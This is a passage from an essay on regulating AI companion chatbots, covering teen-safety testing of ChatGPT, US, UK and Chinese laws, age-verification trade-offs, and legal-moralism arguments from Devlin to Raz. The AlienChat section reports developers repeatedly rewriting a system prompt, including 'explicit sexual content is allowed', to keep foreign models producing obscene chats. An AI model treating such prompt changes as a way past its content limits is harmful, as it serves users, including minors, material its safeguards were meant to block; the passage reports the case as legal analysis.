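Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews children's media and technology, tested ChatGPT for Teens and rated it an "unacceptable risk". Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that the testers examined the three promises they thought parents would hear: the chatbot would alert parents if their child was in trouble, would not act like the child's friend, and would help with learning instead of just doing the homework. On all three, the testers found that it behaved much like the earlier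 ChatGPT.

Common Sense Media also campaigns for regulation, and its founder praised New York's new law, so it is not a neutral judge of what counts as acceptable. The tests show how the chatbot behaved, not whether it harmed any teenagers. Still, a parent who relies on a promised alert is worse off if the alert never comes, because she may stop watching for trouble herself.

### The laws compared

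The new rules differ most in whether they target sexual content, romance or companionship in general, and in what a provider must do when it does not know a user's age.

| Measure | Main rule for minors | Finding out users' ages | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most US state companion laws | Reasonable measures against sexual content and manipulation | Duties apply if the provider knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor | Some in force, others from 2027 |
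| California SB 1119 | Safer default settings, risk assessments, audits and parental controls | Check everyone, or treat everyone as a child | Most duties from 1 July 2027 |
| New York S9051B | No "unsafe" features, including simulated relationships | Check before giving anyone these features | From 1 January 2027 |
| UK plan | No romantic companions, and limits on "intimate functionalities" elsewhere | An age gate | Announced June 2026 |
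| US GUARD Act | No AI companions at all | Age checks for every user, as introduced | Passed a Senate committee |

Tobey and colleagues report that ten of the twelve state companion laws generally require providers to block sexual content for minors, avoid rewards that prolong use, stop the chatbot from discouraging a child from going to an adult for help, and give parents control over privacy and screen time. If a duty applies only when a provider knows a user's age, the provider has a reason not to find out. Colorado and Georgia address this by requiring providers to estimate ages, although Georgia requires it only in proportion to the risk of sexual content. Connecticut forbids a company to offer minors a companion if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions.

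California's governor signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. Under the law, an operator can choose to check ages and exclude minors, admit minors with special protections, or apply those protections to all users (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). The protections include turning off the chatbot's long-term memory and push notifications by default. If a child appears to be at imminent risk of suicide, the operator must alert a linked parent or offer the child direct access to a crisis line, a choice that matters if the child is afraid of a parent.

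According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis of *SB 1119*, industry groups considered the bill too burdensome and opposed it unless the legislature amended it, and one argued that its costs would fall disproportionately on startups.

Senator Hawley's GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with them. It passed committee unanimously on 30 April, according to his office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*, in The Record, reports that civil liberties and privacy groups called the bill's language too broad. A later bill from Senators Kim and Husted would impose a narrower ban, on romantic interactions with children, and require safeguards for parents,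 according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026).

The House passed a children's online safety package in June, and PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) describes how it differs from the Senate's versions. A Senate committee then advanced four rival proposals, some of them on chatbots. Several senators had called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. In mid-November, senators still hoped to pass online safety legislation through the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*, 2026).

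### New York's twelve barred features

New York's law goes furthest into the details of conversation. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features":

1. Suggesting that the chatbot is human, is alive or feels emotions.
2. Claiming or implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority.
3. Offering personal opinions or making emotional appeals.
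4. Flattery or sycophancy.
5. Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions.
6. Using personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session.
7. Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature.
8. Any other simulation of companionship, or deception of minors, that the attorney general identifies in regulations.
9. Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse.
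10. Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professionals and trusted adults.
11. Putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's own safety guardrails.
12. Sexually explicit material.

Liberals and moralists can easily agree on the last four. Few people defend deception either, though a 15-year-old who asks a chatbot to play a pirate wants it to say, in character, that it is alive. The ban on personal relationships is more controversial because it rules out friendship, and the ban on opinions might stop a chatbot from saying which of two essays it thinks is better. Levy quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, who asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

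The law covers nearly any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation, with exceptions for customer service, workplace tools and narrow research or technical tools. It prohibits the twelve features for every user unless the provider has used an approved method to establish that the user is not a minor. Silverstein (2026) points out in *New York Restricts AI Chatbot Features for Minors Beginning January 1, 2027* that the restrictions therefore apply to anyone not confirmed to be an adult. An adult in New York who refuses the check should get a general assistant that offers no personal opinions and does not remember what he told it about his life the day before. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $25,000, so most providers will probably prefer to check users' ages.

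### What teenagers use companions for

In June 2026, the British government announced that it would ban under-16s from social media and under-18s from "romantic companion" chatbots. Drawing on a survey he ran with Vian Bakir in 2025, McStay (2026) argues in *Intimate Functionality* that the focus on romance mistakes the main danger.

The survey covered 1,009 British 13- to 18-year-olds who had used AI companions. They made up about 79 percent of the 1,279 teenagers screened, though the survey defined "companion" broadly, and 78 percent of the users said they used ChatGPT. The most common reason for using a companion was to get advice, followed by entertainment and curiosity. Romance and sex were the least common reasons, at around 5 percent.

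Just over half of the users had confided something serious to an AI, and 56 percent believed AI companions can really think. Two thirds said AI had no effect on their friendships, while 7 percent were withdrawing into relationships with AI.

If these answers are roughly right, a rule against sexual roleplay would not cover what most teenagers do with companions. It would not apply to a girl who tells ChatGPT about her eating disorder every night, or to a boy who believes that only the chatbot understands him. A law limited to dedicated companion apps would miss even more. Lobbying could widen this gap. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies want exemptions for some of their key products.

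Rules on sexual content could still be useful even though few teenagers in the survey reported sexual use. Five percent of a million teenage users would be 50,000 people, and teenagers may not admit to sexual use in a survey. A rare use can also be the most harmful one. In addition, a conversation that begins as entertainment can become a romance, so teenagers' reasons for opening an app do not show how they will end up using it.

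McStay would regulate "emulated empathy", design that makes a system appear to care when it feels nothing. He recommends a technical standard from a working group that he chaired. This approach would cover ChatGPT as well as Replika, but McStay concedes that empathic design is very hard to define in a statute. Regulating it could also take away something useful, because a warm answer may be better than a cold one when a teenager asks for advice about a bereavement. The trials on warmth described earlier don't settle this, since they tested only adults.

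ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* opposes bans for minors because they would lose benefits such as patient tutoring and a safe place to try out parts of their personality. The think tank also expects teenagers to get round bans with VPNs or their parents' details. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) prefers parental controls, industry standards and safeguards against documented harms. Parental controls would have helped Sewell only if his parents had known what the app did, and Garcia said they did not.

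### How age checks affect adults

Age assurance can be almost effortless for an adult. In California, a phone's operating system will give apps the age bracket it collected when someone set up the account, so a child who borrows a parent's phone may pass as an adult. When a user arrives through a web browser, the state's proposed rules would accept an age estimate from a facial scan, a government ID, or a cryptographic proof that reveals only whether the person is a minor, but not the user's own statement of their age.

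An ID check threatens privacy most when the service is intimate. A stolen record could connect a named person to a private sexual conversation. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained ID photos of about 70,000 users, which a contractor had used to handle disputes about age. New York's law reduces this risk by requiring providers to delete the information immediately after the check, with narrow exceptions. Until the state's detailed rules take effect, providers must also offer at least one method that does not rely on government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the provider.

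Age estimates also wrongly admit some minors and refuse some adults. If a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100,000 belong to minors, and its check misjudges 10 percent of each group, it would admit 10,000 minors and refuse 90,000 adults.

| | Admitted as adults | Refused as minors |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 minors | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| 900,000 adults | 810,000 | 90,000 |

The check is correct nine times out of ten, yet half of the people it refuses are adults, because the service has nine adults for every minor. It also lets in 10,000 minors. The company could admit fewer minors by refusing everyone who looks under 25, but it would then turn away more young adults.

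The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that OpenAI's age prediction system had at one point classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. At that rate, 12,000 minors in the example would get in instead of 10,000. The figure does not measure how many adults the system treated as children, so nobody can use it to work out the burden on adults.

The burden on adults also depends on whether they can reverse a refusal and what they lose if they don't. OpenAI lets adults correct a mistake by proving their age, so most of the 90,000 in such a system could get back in if they were willing to send a selfie or an ID. Some would rather give up the feature, which is a larger loss if it is a companion they have had for two years than if it is one kind of story.

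California's law lets a provider avoid age checks by giving everyone the children's version. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the US Supreme Court rejected a law because it left adults "reading only what is fit for children". California does not force any company to give adults the children's version, but adults would be in much the same position if every large provider decided that age checks were too expensive.

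### Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton

In June 2025, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that required commercial websites to verify that visitors were adults if more than a third of the sites' content was sexual material harmful to minors. A trade association for the adult industry had argued that the law violated adults' constitutional right to free speech, but the Court ruled against it by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*.

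Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, started from *Ginsberg*, under which a state may keep minors from material that is obscene for them even if adults have a right to it. He reasoned that this power includes the ordinary means of enforcing it, such as requiring proof of age, as states do for alcohol and tobacco. Because adults have no right to avoid the age check, he concluded that the burden on them is incidental and that the law had to pass only "intermediate scrutiny", which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than it needs to.

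In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan argued that the law directly burdened adults because of the content they wanted to see. She would have applied strict scrutiny, which would have required Texas to show that no less restrictive method would protect children as well. She thought Texas might have met that standard. She also thought that showing a driving licence to a shop assistant was different from giving a website a record of one's sexual tastes. The difference is greater for AI companions, because a chat log records what users wrote as well as what they looked at.

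The decision means American states can probably require age checks for sexually explicit roleplay. It gives less support to checks for friendship, flattery or memory, which are not obscene for minors. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court applied strict scrutiny to a California law against selling violent video games to minors and struck it down, holding that a state has no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter. Much of New York's list could also face strict scrutiny if a companion's words are speech. The state has a much easier case if they are not, or if the list regulates a product's design. The *Garcia* settlement left open whether a companion's words are speech, so that question will probably return to court.

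## Legal moralism: the arguments for and against enforcing morality

Age checks don't stop case 1, an adult's sexual roleplay with a fictional adult. Some legislators would stop it even if it harms nobody, because they think it is degrading. This is legal moralism, and its defenders have given at least three arguments for it. Devlin argued that private vice can weaken the shared morality that holds a society together. The American legal philosopher Michael Moore argues that wrongdoing deserves punishment whether or not it has a victim. Perfectionists such as Robert George think the state should help people live well. It matters which argument a legislator has in mind, because an argument for punishing people may not support a tax or a warning.

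### Devlin's argument from shared morality

Devlin began with the rule that a victim's consent is no defence to murder. If the criminal law existed only to protect individuals, he reasoned, they should be able to give up its protection. He concluded that killing someone at their own request is an offence against society because it violates the principle that human life is sacred. Hart instead explained the rule as a way to protect people from their own choices.

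Devlin's general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A society is held together partly by shared ideas about right and wrong, and will disintegrate if its members lose them.
2. Immoral conduct can weaken these shared ideas, even when it takes place in private.
3. A society may use the law to protect whatever it needs in order to exist.
4. So a society may use the law against private immorality.

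Devlin compared vice to treason because he thought a society needs an established morality as much as it needs an established government. He also thought it matters how many people practise a vice. A man who gets drunk at home every night may hurt only himself, but Devlin asked what sort of society it would be if a quarter or half of the population did the same.

The conclusion gives society a right that it need not always use. Devlin would punish only conduct beyond the "limits of tolerance", which he looked for in the feelings of a reasonable person, meaning the man in the street rather than a philosopher. Twelve randomly chosen jurors should be able to agree, after discussion, that the conduct is immoral. The majority must feel real reprobation, not just dislike. Disgust is a good sign of reprobation if it is "deeply felt and not manufactured". Society must also have calmly judged the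 practice injurious.

Case 1 would probably fail this test in the United States. If one in five adults has interacted romantically with an AI companion, as the survey mentioned earlier roughly suggests, a random jury of twelve has about a 93 percent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.8^12). Those interactions might not have been sexual, and some of those jurors might condemn what they had done, but unanimous disgust seems unlikely.

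Devlin's other principles also favour restraint. He held that lawmakers should respect privacy as far as possible and be slow to act on new moral questions, because indignation may fade within a generation and leave the law without support. He was more tolerant in practice than his reputation suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Limits of Law*, he did not think public feeling against private homosexual sex was strong or widespread enough to put it beyond toleration.

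Devlin's argument threatens companies more than it does users. He observed that English law left fornication alone but punished brothel-keepers. He attributed this to a general abhorrence of commercialised vice and admitted that there was no logic in it. A legislature with the same attitude could leave the user in case 1 alone and close the app. Devlin also pointed out that courts would not enforce a lease on a house let for immoral purposes. If courts treated companion apps the same way, a Replika subscriber who had paid for erotic roleplay could not sue when the company removed it.

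Milder measures are easier to support on Devlin's view. He thought most societies see fornication as a weakness they can limit but not eliminate, and a tax on sexual roleplay would suit that attitude. He also saw teaching as a way to maintain morality, so he would have welcomed public criticism. But these measures still assume that the public shares a moral objection to roleplay.

### Hart's replies

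In *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963), Hart pointed out that enforcing morality hurts both offenders, who lose their liberty or property, and people who never offend but give up something they want because they fear punishment. Anyone who supports enforcement therefore has to justify it, and the popularity of a moral rule is not a justification. Hart called the morality that a group actually accepts its positive morality, and the principles we use to judge social institutions critical morality. Some societies have punished association between white and black people, and their positive morality supported this, but we can still ask whether they were right.

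Devlin's third premise is a general principle about what any society may do, so his argument does not rely on popularity alone. Hart doubted that principle too, arguing that it might be better for a society to disintegrate if it were devoted mainly to the cruel persecution of a minority.

Hart's best-known objection is to Devlin's claim that private sexual immorality threatens society. Hart found no historical evidence for the claim and gave it no more credit than the emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. Devlin could avoid the need for evidence by defining a society by its present morality, so that any moral change would destroy it. Hart observed that we could then never say a society's morality had changed, only that one society had disappeared and another had taken its place.

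Hart accepted that every society needs some shared rules, such as limits on violence and basic standards of honesty and promise-keeping. The harm principle already allows laws that protect people from violence and fraud. Case 1 breaks none of these rules.

A more careful version of Devlin's argument concerns the period after people have abandoned an old morality and before they have adopted a new one. In a chapter reproduced on The Victorian Web as *Devlin's Disintegration Thesis*, the philosopher C. L. Ten replies that people usually question only part of their morality at a time, and that Devlin gave no evidence that losing one part undermines the rest. For example, someone who comes to think sexual roleplay is acceptable may still think theft is wrong.

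Ten also responds to the example of mass drunkenness, arguing that it would damage a society whether or not people disapproved of it, as would mass celibacy, which nobody proposes to ban. If half of all adults gave up human partners for AI companions, the effects might be serious, but the objection would then be to those effects, and Mill's followers could consider it as a claim about harm.

Many scholars now think better of Devlin. Lacey (2022) writes in *Patrick Devlin’s The Enforcement of Morals revisited* that criminal law theorists in the mid-1960s generally thought Hart had won, but that well over half of the contributors to a 2013 journal special issue thought Devlin had the better argument. The philosopher Stefaan Cuypers defends a qualified moral conservatism that extends to sexual morality.

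The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, however, that Devlin's successors have mostly rejected his account of morality. He told lawmakers to look for the common belief, whether or not it was true. Later moralists usually want to enforce critical morality, meaning moral principles that are justified. Steven Wall's *Enforcing Morality*, for example, defends a presumption that the criminal law may enforce critical morality even when the conduct neither harms nor disrespects anybody else. A moralist of this kind has to show that roleplay is wrong, and polls showing that people disapprove of it wouldn't be enough.

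### Ronald Dworkin on prejudice

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin criticised Devlin's test on different grounds in a 1966 article. *objectivity in law and morality* (2014), a commentary on Dworkin's work, describes him as criticising the idea that public opinion is a criterion of morality. Dworkin agreed that lawmakers may take a community's morality into account but denied that strong feelings are enough to show what that morality is. He argued that a moral position needs reasons, and that some things people offer as reasons don't qualify.

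Suppose a voter says that sexual roleplay with a chatbot makes her skin crawl. For Dworkin, this reaction cannot justify a moral view, though a moral view may explain why she reacts that way. If she says that men who do it are a lower type of person, she is expressing a prejudice. If she says it makes them violent, but would not accept such weak evidence on any other subject, she is rationalising. If she says that everyone knows it is wrong, she is repeating what others think.

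She could give a better reason: sex is a way for two people to give themselves to each other, so it is wrong to imitate it with something that cannot give anything. That is a moral position if she holds it sincerely and applies it consistently. Dworkin would ask what she thinks of erotic novels and vibrators. If she doesn't object to them, she needs to explain how the chatbot differs.

Devlin could reply that ordinary people are often right about things they can't explain, as with cruelty to animals. He thought moral judgements rest on common sense more than on reasoning, and he did not want an educated elite to decide which of them count. But Dworkin did not require philosophical training, and a voter who objects to cruelty to a dog because the dog suffers has given a good reason.

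Dworkin's argument has another limit. It stops a legislature from treating disgust as proof of a moral consensus, and so blocks a ban, a tax or an official warning that rests on disgust alone. But it does not show that the legislature should leave private conduct alone when the public has a real consensus and good reasons. The voter can still criticise roleplay, but she will need to give a reason if she wants to persuade anyone.

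### Moore's argument from deserved punishment

Moore does not claim that vice endangers society. He is a retributivist, which means he thinks people who culpably do wrong deserve punishment and that it is good in itself for them to receive it. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. It is good in itself for culpable wrongdoers to receive the punishment they deserve.
2. The aim of the criminal law is to bring this about.
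3. So the fact that conduct is wrong is always a reason to make it a crime, and the reason is stronger when the wrongdoers deserve more punishment.
4. A legislature should make the conduct a crime if this reason outweighs the reasons against doing so.

The argument challenges liberals because Feinberg's own definition of harm requires a wrong. Moore thinks we care about harming people without their consent because it "breaches our moral obligations". If theft is punishable because it is wrong, liberals have to explain why wrongs without victims never justify punishment.

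Moore nevertheless expects his theory to lead to quite liberal laws. Thaysen (2017), in *Infidelity and the Possibility of a Liberal Legal Moralism*, finds only three prohibitions that Moore says his theory supports and liberalism does not: those on cruelty to animals, the mutilation of dead bodies and the extinction of a species.

A moralist can justify restricting case 1 only if sexual roleplay with a fictional adult is wrong. Moore offers little support for that premise, because he thinks morality is largely unconcerned with the sexual customs of his society. He thinks it "trivializes morality" to suppose that there are moral rules about which organs people put where. He would probably see no wrong in case 1, and so no moralist reason to restrict it.

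Someone with a stricter view of sex could still use Moore's framework, but would face his presumption in favour of liberty. Moore holds that there is always some reason not to coerce people, because coercion takes away opportunities, leaves people less room to choose to do right, and frustrates their ordinary wish to make their own decisions. His other reasons against coercion are reasonable doubt about whether the conduct is wrong, the difficulty of writing a clear and general law, and the cost of enforcement.

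Suppose case 1 is a minor wrong, about as bad as enjoying a cruel joke alone. The user then deserves little punishment, so the reason for a ban is weak, and the reasons against it are stronger. People disagree in good faith about whether the conduct is wrong at all. Legislators would have to separate sexual roleplay from the writing of erotic fiction, and somebody would have to screen intimate conversations. Moore also warns that banning prostitution raises its price and attracts organised crime. A ban on roleplay might have a similar but milder effect by pushing users towards software without safeguards.

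Thaysen doubts that the presumption is as strong as Moore thinks. Infidelity is normally wrong, since it often breaks a promise and can hurt the deceived partner badly, and Thaysen argues that none of Moore's reasons against criminalisation outweighs this. If Thaysen is right, Moore must either revise his theory or accept that infidelity should be a crime, which few liberals would do.

If Thaysen is right, Moore's framework might also apply to a married man who hides his sexual roleplay with a chatbot from his wife. It is unclear whether a chatbot can be the third party in an affair. Even if it can, the wrong is deceiving his wife or breaking a promise to her, so the argument would not apply to a single man having the same conversation.

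Moore's argument gives little support to anything milder than punishment. In *Legal Moralism Revisited*, Moore (2017) says that a principle of criminal legislation sets the proper aims of criminal prohibitions and tests whether legislatures have met them. A tax does not give wrongdoers what they deserve, since it charges everyone who buys the service, and a warning punishes nobody. Moore also rejects criminal laws meant to improve the wrongdoer. If the case for a criminal ban fails, his theory offers no milder legal measure in its place, though anyone may still criticise the conduct.

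### Feinberg on harmless wrongdoing

Feinberg answered legal moralism in *Harmless Wrongdoing*, the last of his four volumes on criminal law. He granted that some things are bad even though they wrong nobody, and he called some of these "free-floating" evils because they are not tied to anyone's interests. But he doubted that preventing them could justify taking away a person's liberty.

When the state imprisons a thief, it can point to somebody with a grievance against him. If it imprisoned the user in case 1, he would lose his freedom even though nobody had a grievance against him and nobody would be better off. Hart similarly found it hard to see why obedience out of fear should be valuable when there is no victim to protect.

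Moore would reply that this assumes what Feinberg has to prove, because if deserved punishment is good in itself, nobody has to gain from it. This reply depends largely on whether retributivism is convincing in cases without victims, and the examples that make it convincing usually involve something close to a victim. For example, a tortured dog suffers, and mutilating a corpse may harm the person who died, since Feinberg thought that people have interests that survive their death.

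The writer Irving Kristol proposed a harder example, in which gladiators fight to the death before a paying crowd and everyone involved is a consenting adult. Most people would want to stop the fight. Feinberg could argue that a crowd that learns to enjoy killing may become dangerous to others. Kristol's supporters can answer that they would ban the fight even if the spectators never harmed anyone afterward.

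Feinberg distinguished two kinds of liberalism in response to such examples. Bold liberals think harmless evils are never a good reason for a criminal law, while cautious liberals give them some weight, but hardly ever enough to justify one. The gladiator example may refute bold liberalism, but case 1 doesn't refute the cautious version, because nobody is physically hurt in a scene between a user and a chatbot. Fantasies of abuse, which some people consider wrong in themselves, are a harder case for cautious liberalism.

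### George on the moral environment

Perfectionists are less interested in what wrongdoers deserve than in how people's lives go. Robert George, an American philosopher in the natural law tradition, defended laws against vice in *Making Men Moral* (1993). He accepted that laws can't make people good, since being good requires choosing the right thing for the right reason. But he thought they could help by keeping people from corrupting themselves and setting a bad example, by teaching right from wrong, and by protecting what he called the moral ecology. The argument is:

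1. Some choices damage a person's character, and so make that person's life worse, even if they harm nobody else.
2. People form their characters in a shared moral environment, and the vices of others can degrade it.
3. The law can help to protect this environment and the people in it.
4. So the fact that conduct is a vice gives the state a reason to restrict it.

The third premise is compatible with leaving some vices legal. George draws on Thomas Aquinas, who thought human law should forbid only the more serious vices, from which most people can abstain. George revisited the Hart-Devlin debate in *Social Cohesion and the Legal Enforcement of Morality* (1990). Unlike Devlin, he thinks a state may enforce a moral belief only if it is true.

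George holds that sex belongs in marriage, so he would count case 1 as a vice. A perfectionist with more relaxed views about sex could still worry about the moral environment. One private scene changes very little, as one car adds little to a city's smog. But if every phone offered a lover who never refuses or gets tired, young people might grow up expecting love to be like that, even if they never used a companion themselves.

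*Legal Moralism in Tension with Justice*, a discussion of George's book, reports the liberal objection that the state should not enforce controversial ideas of the good life that some people have no good reason to accept. A perfectionist can answer that liberals also rely on a contested idea, the great value of letting people choose for themselves. But letting people choose at least leaves George free to follow his own view of sex, while a ban would impose that view on everyone else.

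The second reply is that people don't have to share all of their environment. Ten gives the example of nude swimming, where separate beaches can satisfy both the swimmers and the people they would offend. Private chats are even more separate than those beaches, though private habits still affect public life through advertising, conversation and imitation. George's argument is therefore stronger against a billboard for an AI girlfriend than against the chats themselves.

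George's argument could in principle support any of the four measures. Public criticism and official warnings, which teach without forcing anyone, would need the least proof. A tax would need evidence that roleplay does real damage to character, and a criminal ban would need stronger evidence, since George thinks prudence should limit the law.

### Raz on helping without coercing

Joseph Raz agreed with George that governments may act on moral reasons, and he thought autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue what is good. His *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) nevertheless defends a form of the harm principle. For Raz, a person is autonomous if she can shape her own life by choosing among an adequate range of valuable options without others controlling her. He argues that governments should create such options and may try to eliminate repugnant ones, but may not use coercion to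 eliminate repugnant options that are harmless.

He defended this limit on the grounds that coercion expresses domination and disrespect, and that criminal penalties interfere with far more than the bad choice. Someone imprisoned for sexual roleplay also loses his job, his friends and the freedom to go for a walk.

The second reason is strongest against prison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the footballer Jermaine Pennant, who had to wear an electronic tag after a drink-driving conviction but could still play top-division matches with it on, and so kept plenty of valuable options. A rule that makes a provider filter sexual content would take even less from a user, who would lose only one kind of conversation. Raz therefore needs the first reason to oppose such a rule, but Gerald Dworkin disputed it, replying that coercion can show disrespect for someone's conduct without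 showing disrespect for the person.

I think Raz can still object to the filter. If officials decide which harmless fantasies an adult may act out, they are controlling an intimate part of his life, even though he has other options.

Raz allowed governments many ways to act without bans. They could honour artists, fund community centres, or tax some kinds of leisure, such as hunting, more heavily than others. He considered taxation coercive too, and justified only where it helps to protect or promote everyone's autonomy. On this view, a government that prefers human company to AI companions could tax the apps and spend the money on clubs and cheap places to meet. It would have a weaker case for a tax meant only to make roleplay expensive.

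### The argument from displaced love

The perfectionist objection that probably worries most people is that AI companions take the place of human love. Aristotle observed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we don't call a fondness for wine friendship, because the wine can't return it and it would be absurd to wish the wine well for its own sake. The best case against companions extends his point:

1. Mutual love is one of the great goods of human life, and it requires someone who can love you back.
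2. A chatbot cannot love its user back.
3. Companions take up time and desire that would otherwise lead some users to mutual love.
4. So companions make those users' lives worse, even if the users are content.
5. The state may discourage things that make people's lives worse.

A human partner chooses you when she could have chosen someone else, and she can be hurt, change her mind or need you at a bad time. Looking after her is part of what makes the relationship valuable. Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment supports the fourth premise. He imagined a machine that gives people any experience they like while they float in a tank. Many people would refuse to plug in for life, apparently because they want to be loved and not just to feel loved.

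The argument doesn't depend on users being unhappy, so surveys showing that they are satisfied can't refute it. It can also explain why some users' choices matter to others. If many single people in a small town stop dating, those who still want a partner have fewer people to meet.

The third premise is empirical, and the studies described earlier support it only weakly. Case 1 is also a poor example of displacement, since the user may be happily married and spend twenty minutes a week on a story. The argument fits case 2 much better.

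Liberals can also reply that people differ on how much mutual love matters. Monks give up romance for God, and some people are happiest alone. Raz himself thought there were many good ways to live, and that nobody could combine them all. A perfectionist who accepts the monk's life has to explain what, besides the lack of a spouse, makes a quiet life with books, friends and an AI companion worse.

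People also differ in the alternatives they have. For a widower of 85, a woman who has left a violent marriage or a man whose disability keeps him at home, the alternative to a chatbot may be television rather than a loving partner. The perfectionist can answer that a comfortable substitute may stop people from looking for love they could have found, and this is surely true of some users. But lawmakers can't easily write a law that distinguishes those users from the others.

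This makes it very hard to defend a criminal ban on the ground that companions displace human love, because a ban would take companions away from everyone to help an unknown number of people who might find a partner without them. A tax is milder but has a similar fault. A 20 percent tax on a $20 monthly subscription would cost the widower $48 a year without helping him find a human partner, and it would not reach people who use free apps. Funding places where people can meet would help those who want human company without charging anyone for preferring a companion.

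If the evidence supports it, a government could warn users that long sessions may leave them less time for other people. A government notice saying that life with an AI partner is a lesser life would be a moral judgement, and many adults would resent it. Friends, priests and novelists can make that judgement without the state's help, and a friend may know whether the user has anyone else to love.

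## Public morality in courts and legislatures

A state that considers life with an AI partner a lesser life can close the app and imprison its developers. Chinese courts have jailed developers without having to identify a victim. Courts in the United States and Europe also accept public morality as a reason for some laws. They give adults more protection at home, but the law is unsettled on how far this protection extends to the companies that supply them.

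### The AlienChat case

In June 2023, a Shanghai company released AlienChat on the major app platforms and marketed it to young people for intimacy and emotional support. Zhang (2026) reports in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* that the app's two developers connected it to foreign language models without a security assessment or registration. By April 2024, the app had 116,000 registered users. About 24,000 of them had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan (about $520,000), or roughly 150 yuan each. After some users reported AlienChat to the authorities, the police arrested the developers and the service stopped.

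In September 2025, the Xuhui District People's Court convicted both developers of producing obscene material for profit. One received four years in prison and the other 18 months. Examiners had randomly sampled 150 paying users and judged 3,618 (29 percent) of their 12,495 chat segments obscene. According to the Yangtse Evening Post (2026), 141 of the 150 users had at least one such segment. Explicit chats were therefore common among paying users, but the sample left out the 92,000 people who had never paid.

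The main evidence of intent was the system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer gives a model before the user types anything. The developers' prompts included the phrase "explicit sexual content is allowed". *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026) reports that the court thought the model would not have kept producing obscene content without repeated changes to the prompt. The developers' review system checked the characters' background stories but not the conversations.

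Zhou Xiaoyang, a defence lawyer, said his client had changed the prompt to make the companions livelier and more responsive to users' emotions. He argued that foreign models of the time tended to produce sexual replies anyway, and asked the appeal court to allow a test of whether the same prompts would necessarily produce pornography. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court adjourned in January 2026 to consider expert evidence. Zhou told the Southern Metropolis Daily that the court chose the expert who testified in May (网易, *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑*, 2026).

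Zhou's experiment would have been fairly easy to run. A researcher could send the same user messages to the same model with and without the developers' prompt and count the explicit replies. The result would help show who was responsible for the content, but not whether the content harmed anyone.

On 3 December 2026, the appeal court kept both sentences but changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material for profit. Officials had disagreed about the offence throughout the case. The Beijing News (2026) reports that police detained one defendant for producing obscene material and prosecutors eventually charged him with disseminating it. The first court then convicted him of producing it. The sentences could stay the same because one article of China's Criminal Law covers both acts, with the same range of penalties.

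Press accounts of the verdict come from a defendant's family and Zhou and don't include the court's reasons. The reasons matter because the first court had accepted that the chats lacked the characteristics of dissemination. The appeal judges may have thought that sending obscene text to thousands of customers is dissemination, even if each reply reaches only one person. They may instead have relied on the app's popularity rankings and its rewards for people who created characters, which helped particular characters to spread. The difference matters to developers whose apps have no rankings.

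### Private chats and social order

Zhou argued more broadly that nobody had shown any harm, because the chats were one-to-one, users led them, and nobody shared them publicly. "So, did this harm the users in any way?" he asked in the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case*.

Chinese law does not require prosecutors to answer that question, because the offence falls under the public order part of the Criminal Law and needs no individual victim. The first court nevertheless said that the social harm was serious. It cited the quantity of obscene material, the number of members and the money the developers had made, all far above the criminal thresholds. These figures measure the size of the business, and they would show serious harm only if each obscene chat did at least a little harm, which Zhou disputed.

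Other lawyers have tried to fill this gap. Xu Hao, whom Cao quotes, argues that the platform is public even though the chats may appear private, and that unreviewed content can damage users' health, especially that of minors. This argument appeals to harm, so it depends on evidence, and age checks might address the concern about minors. Zhu Wei, a legal scholar in Beijing, argues that pornographic behaviour in private chats stops being a private matter once a profit-driven platform amplifies it. His argument resembles Devlin's point about mass drunkenness. But if one private chat wrongs nobody, it is not obvious why a million should, unless they change how people behave outside the chats.

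An unnamed analyst quoted in the South China Morning Post made the argument from social order most directly. She said that a model designed to generate explicit content "disrupts the order of social administration", even if the chats are private. On this view, the crime is defying the state's control over sexual material, so evidence that users are unharmed is irrelevant.

Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, thinks that developers who provide a tool at most help users to generate pornography, and he questions punishing the helpers when nobody charges the users. Laws sometimes punish the supplier but not the customer, as English law did with brothel-keepers. Liberals can defend that rule where it protects prostitutes from exploitation. AlienChat had no human performers for its owners to exploit, so that defence doesn't apply.

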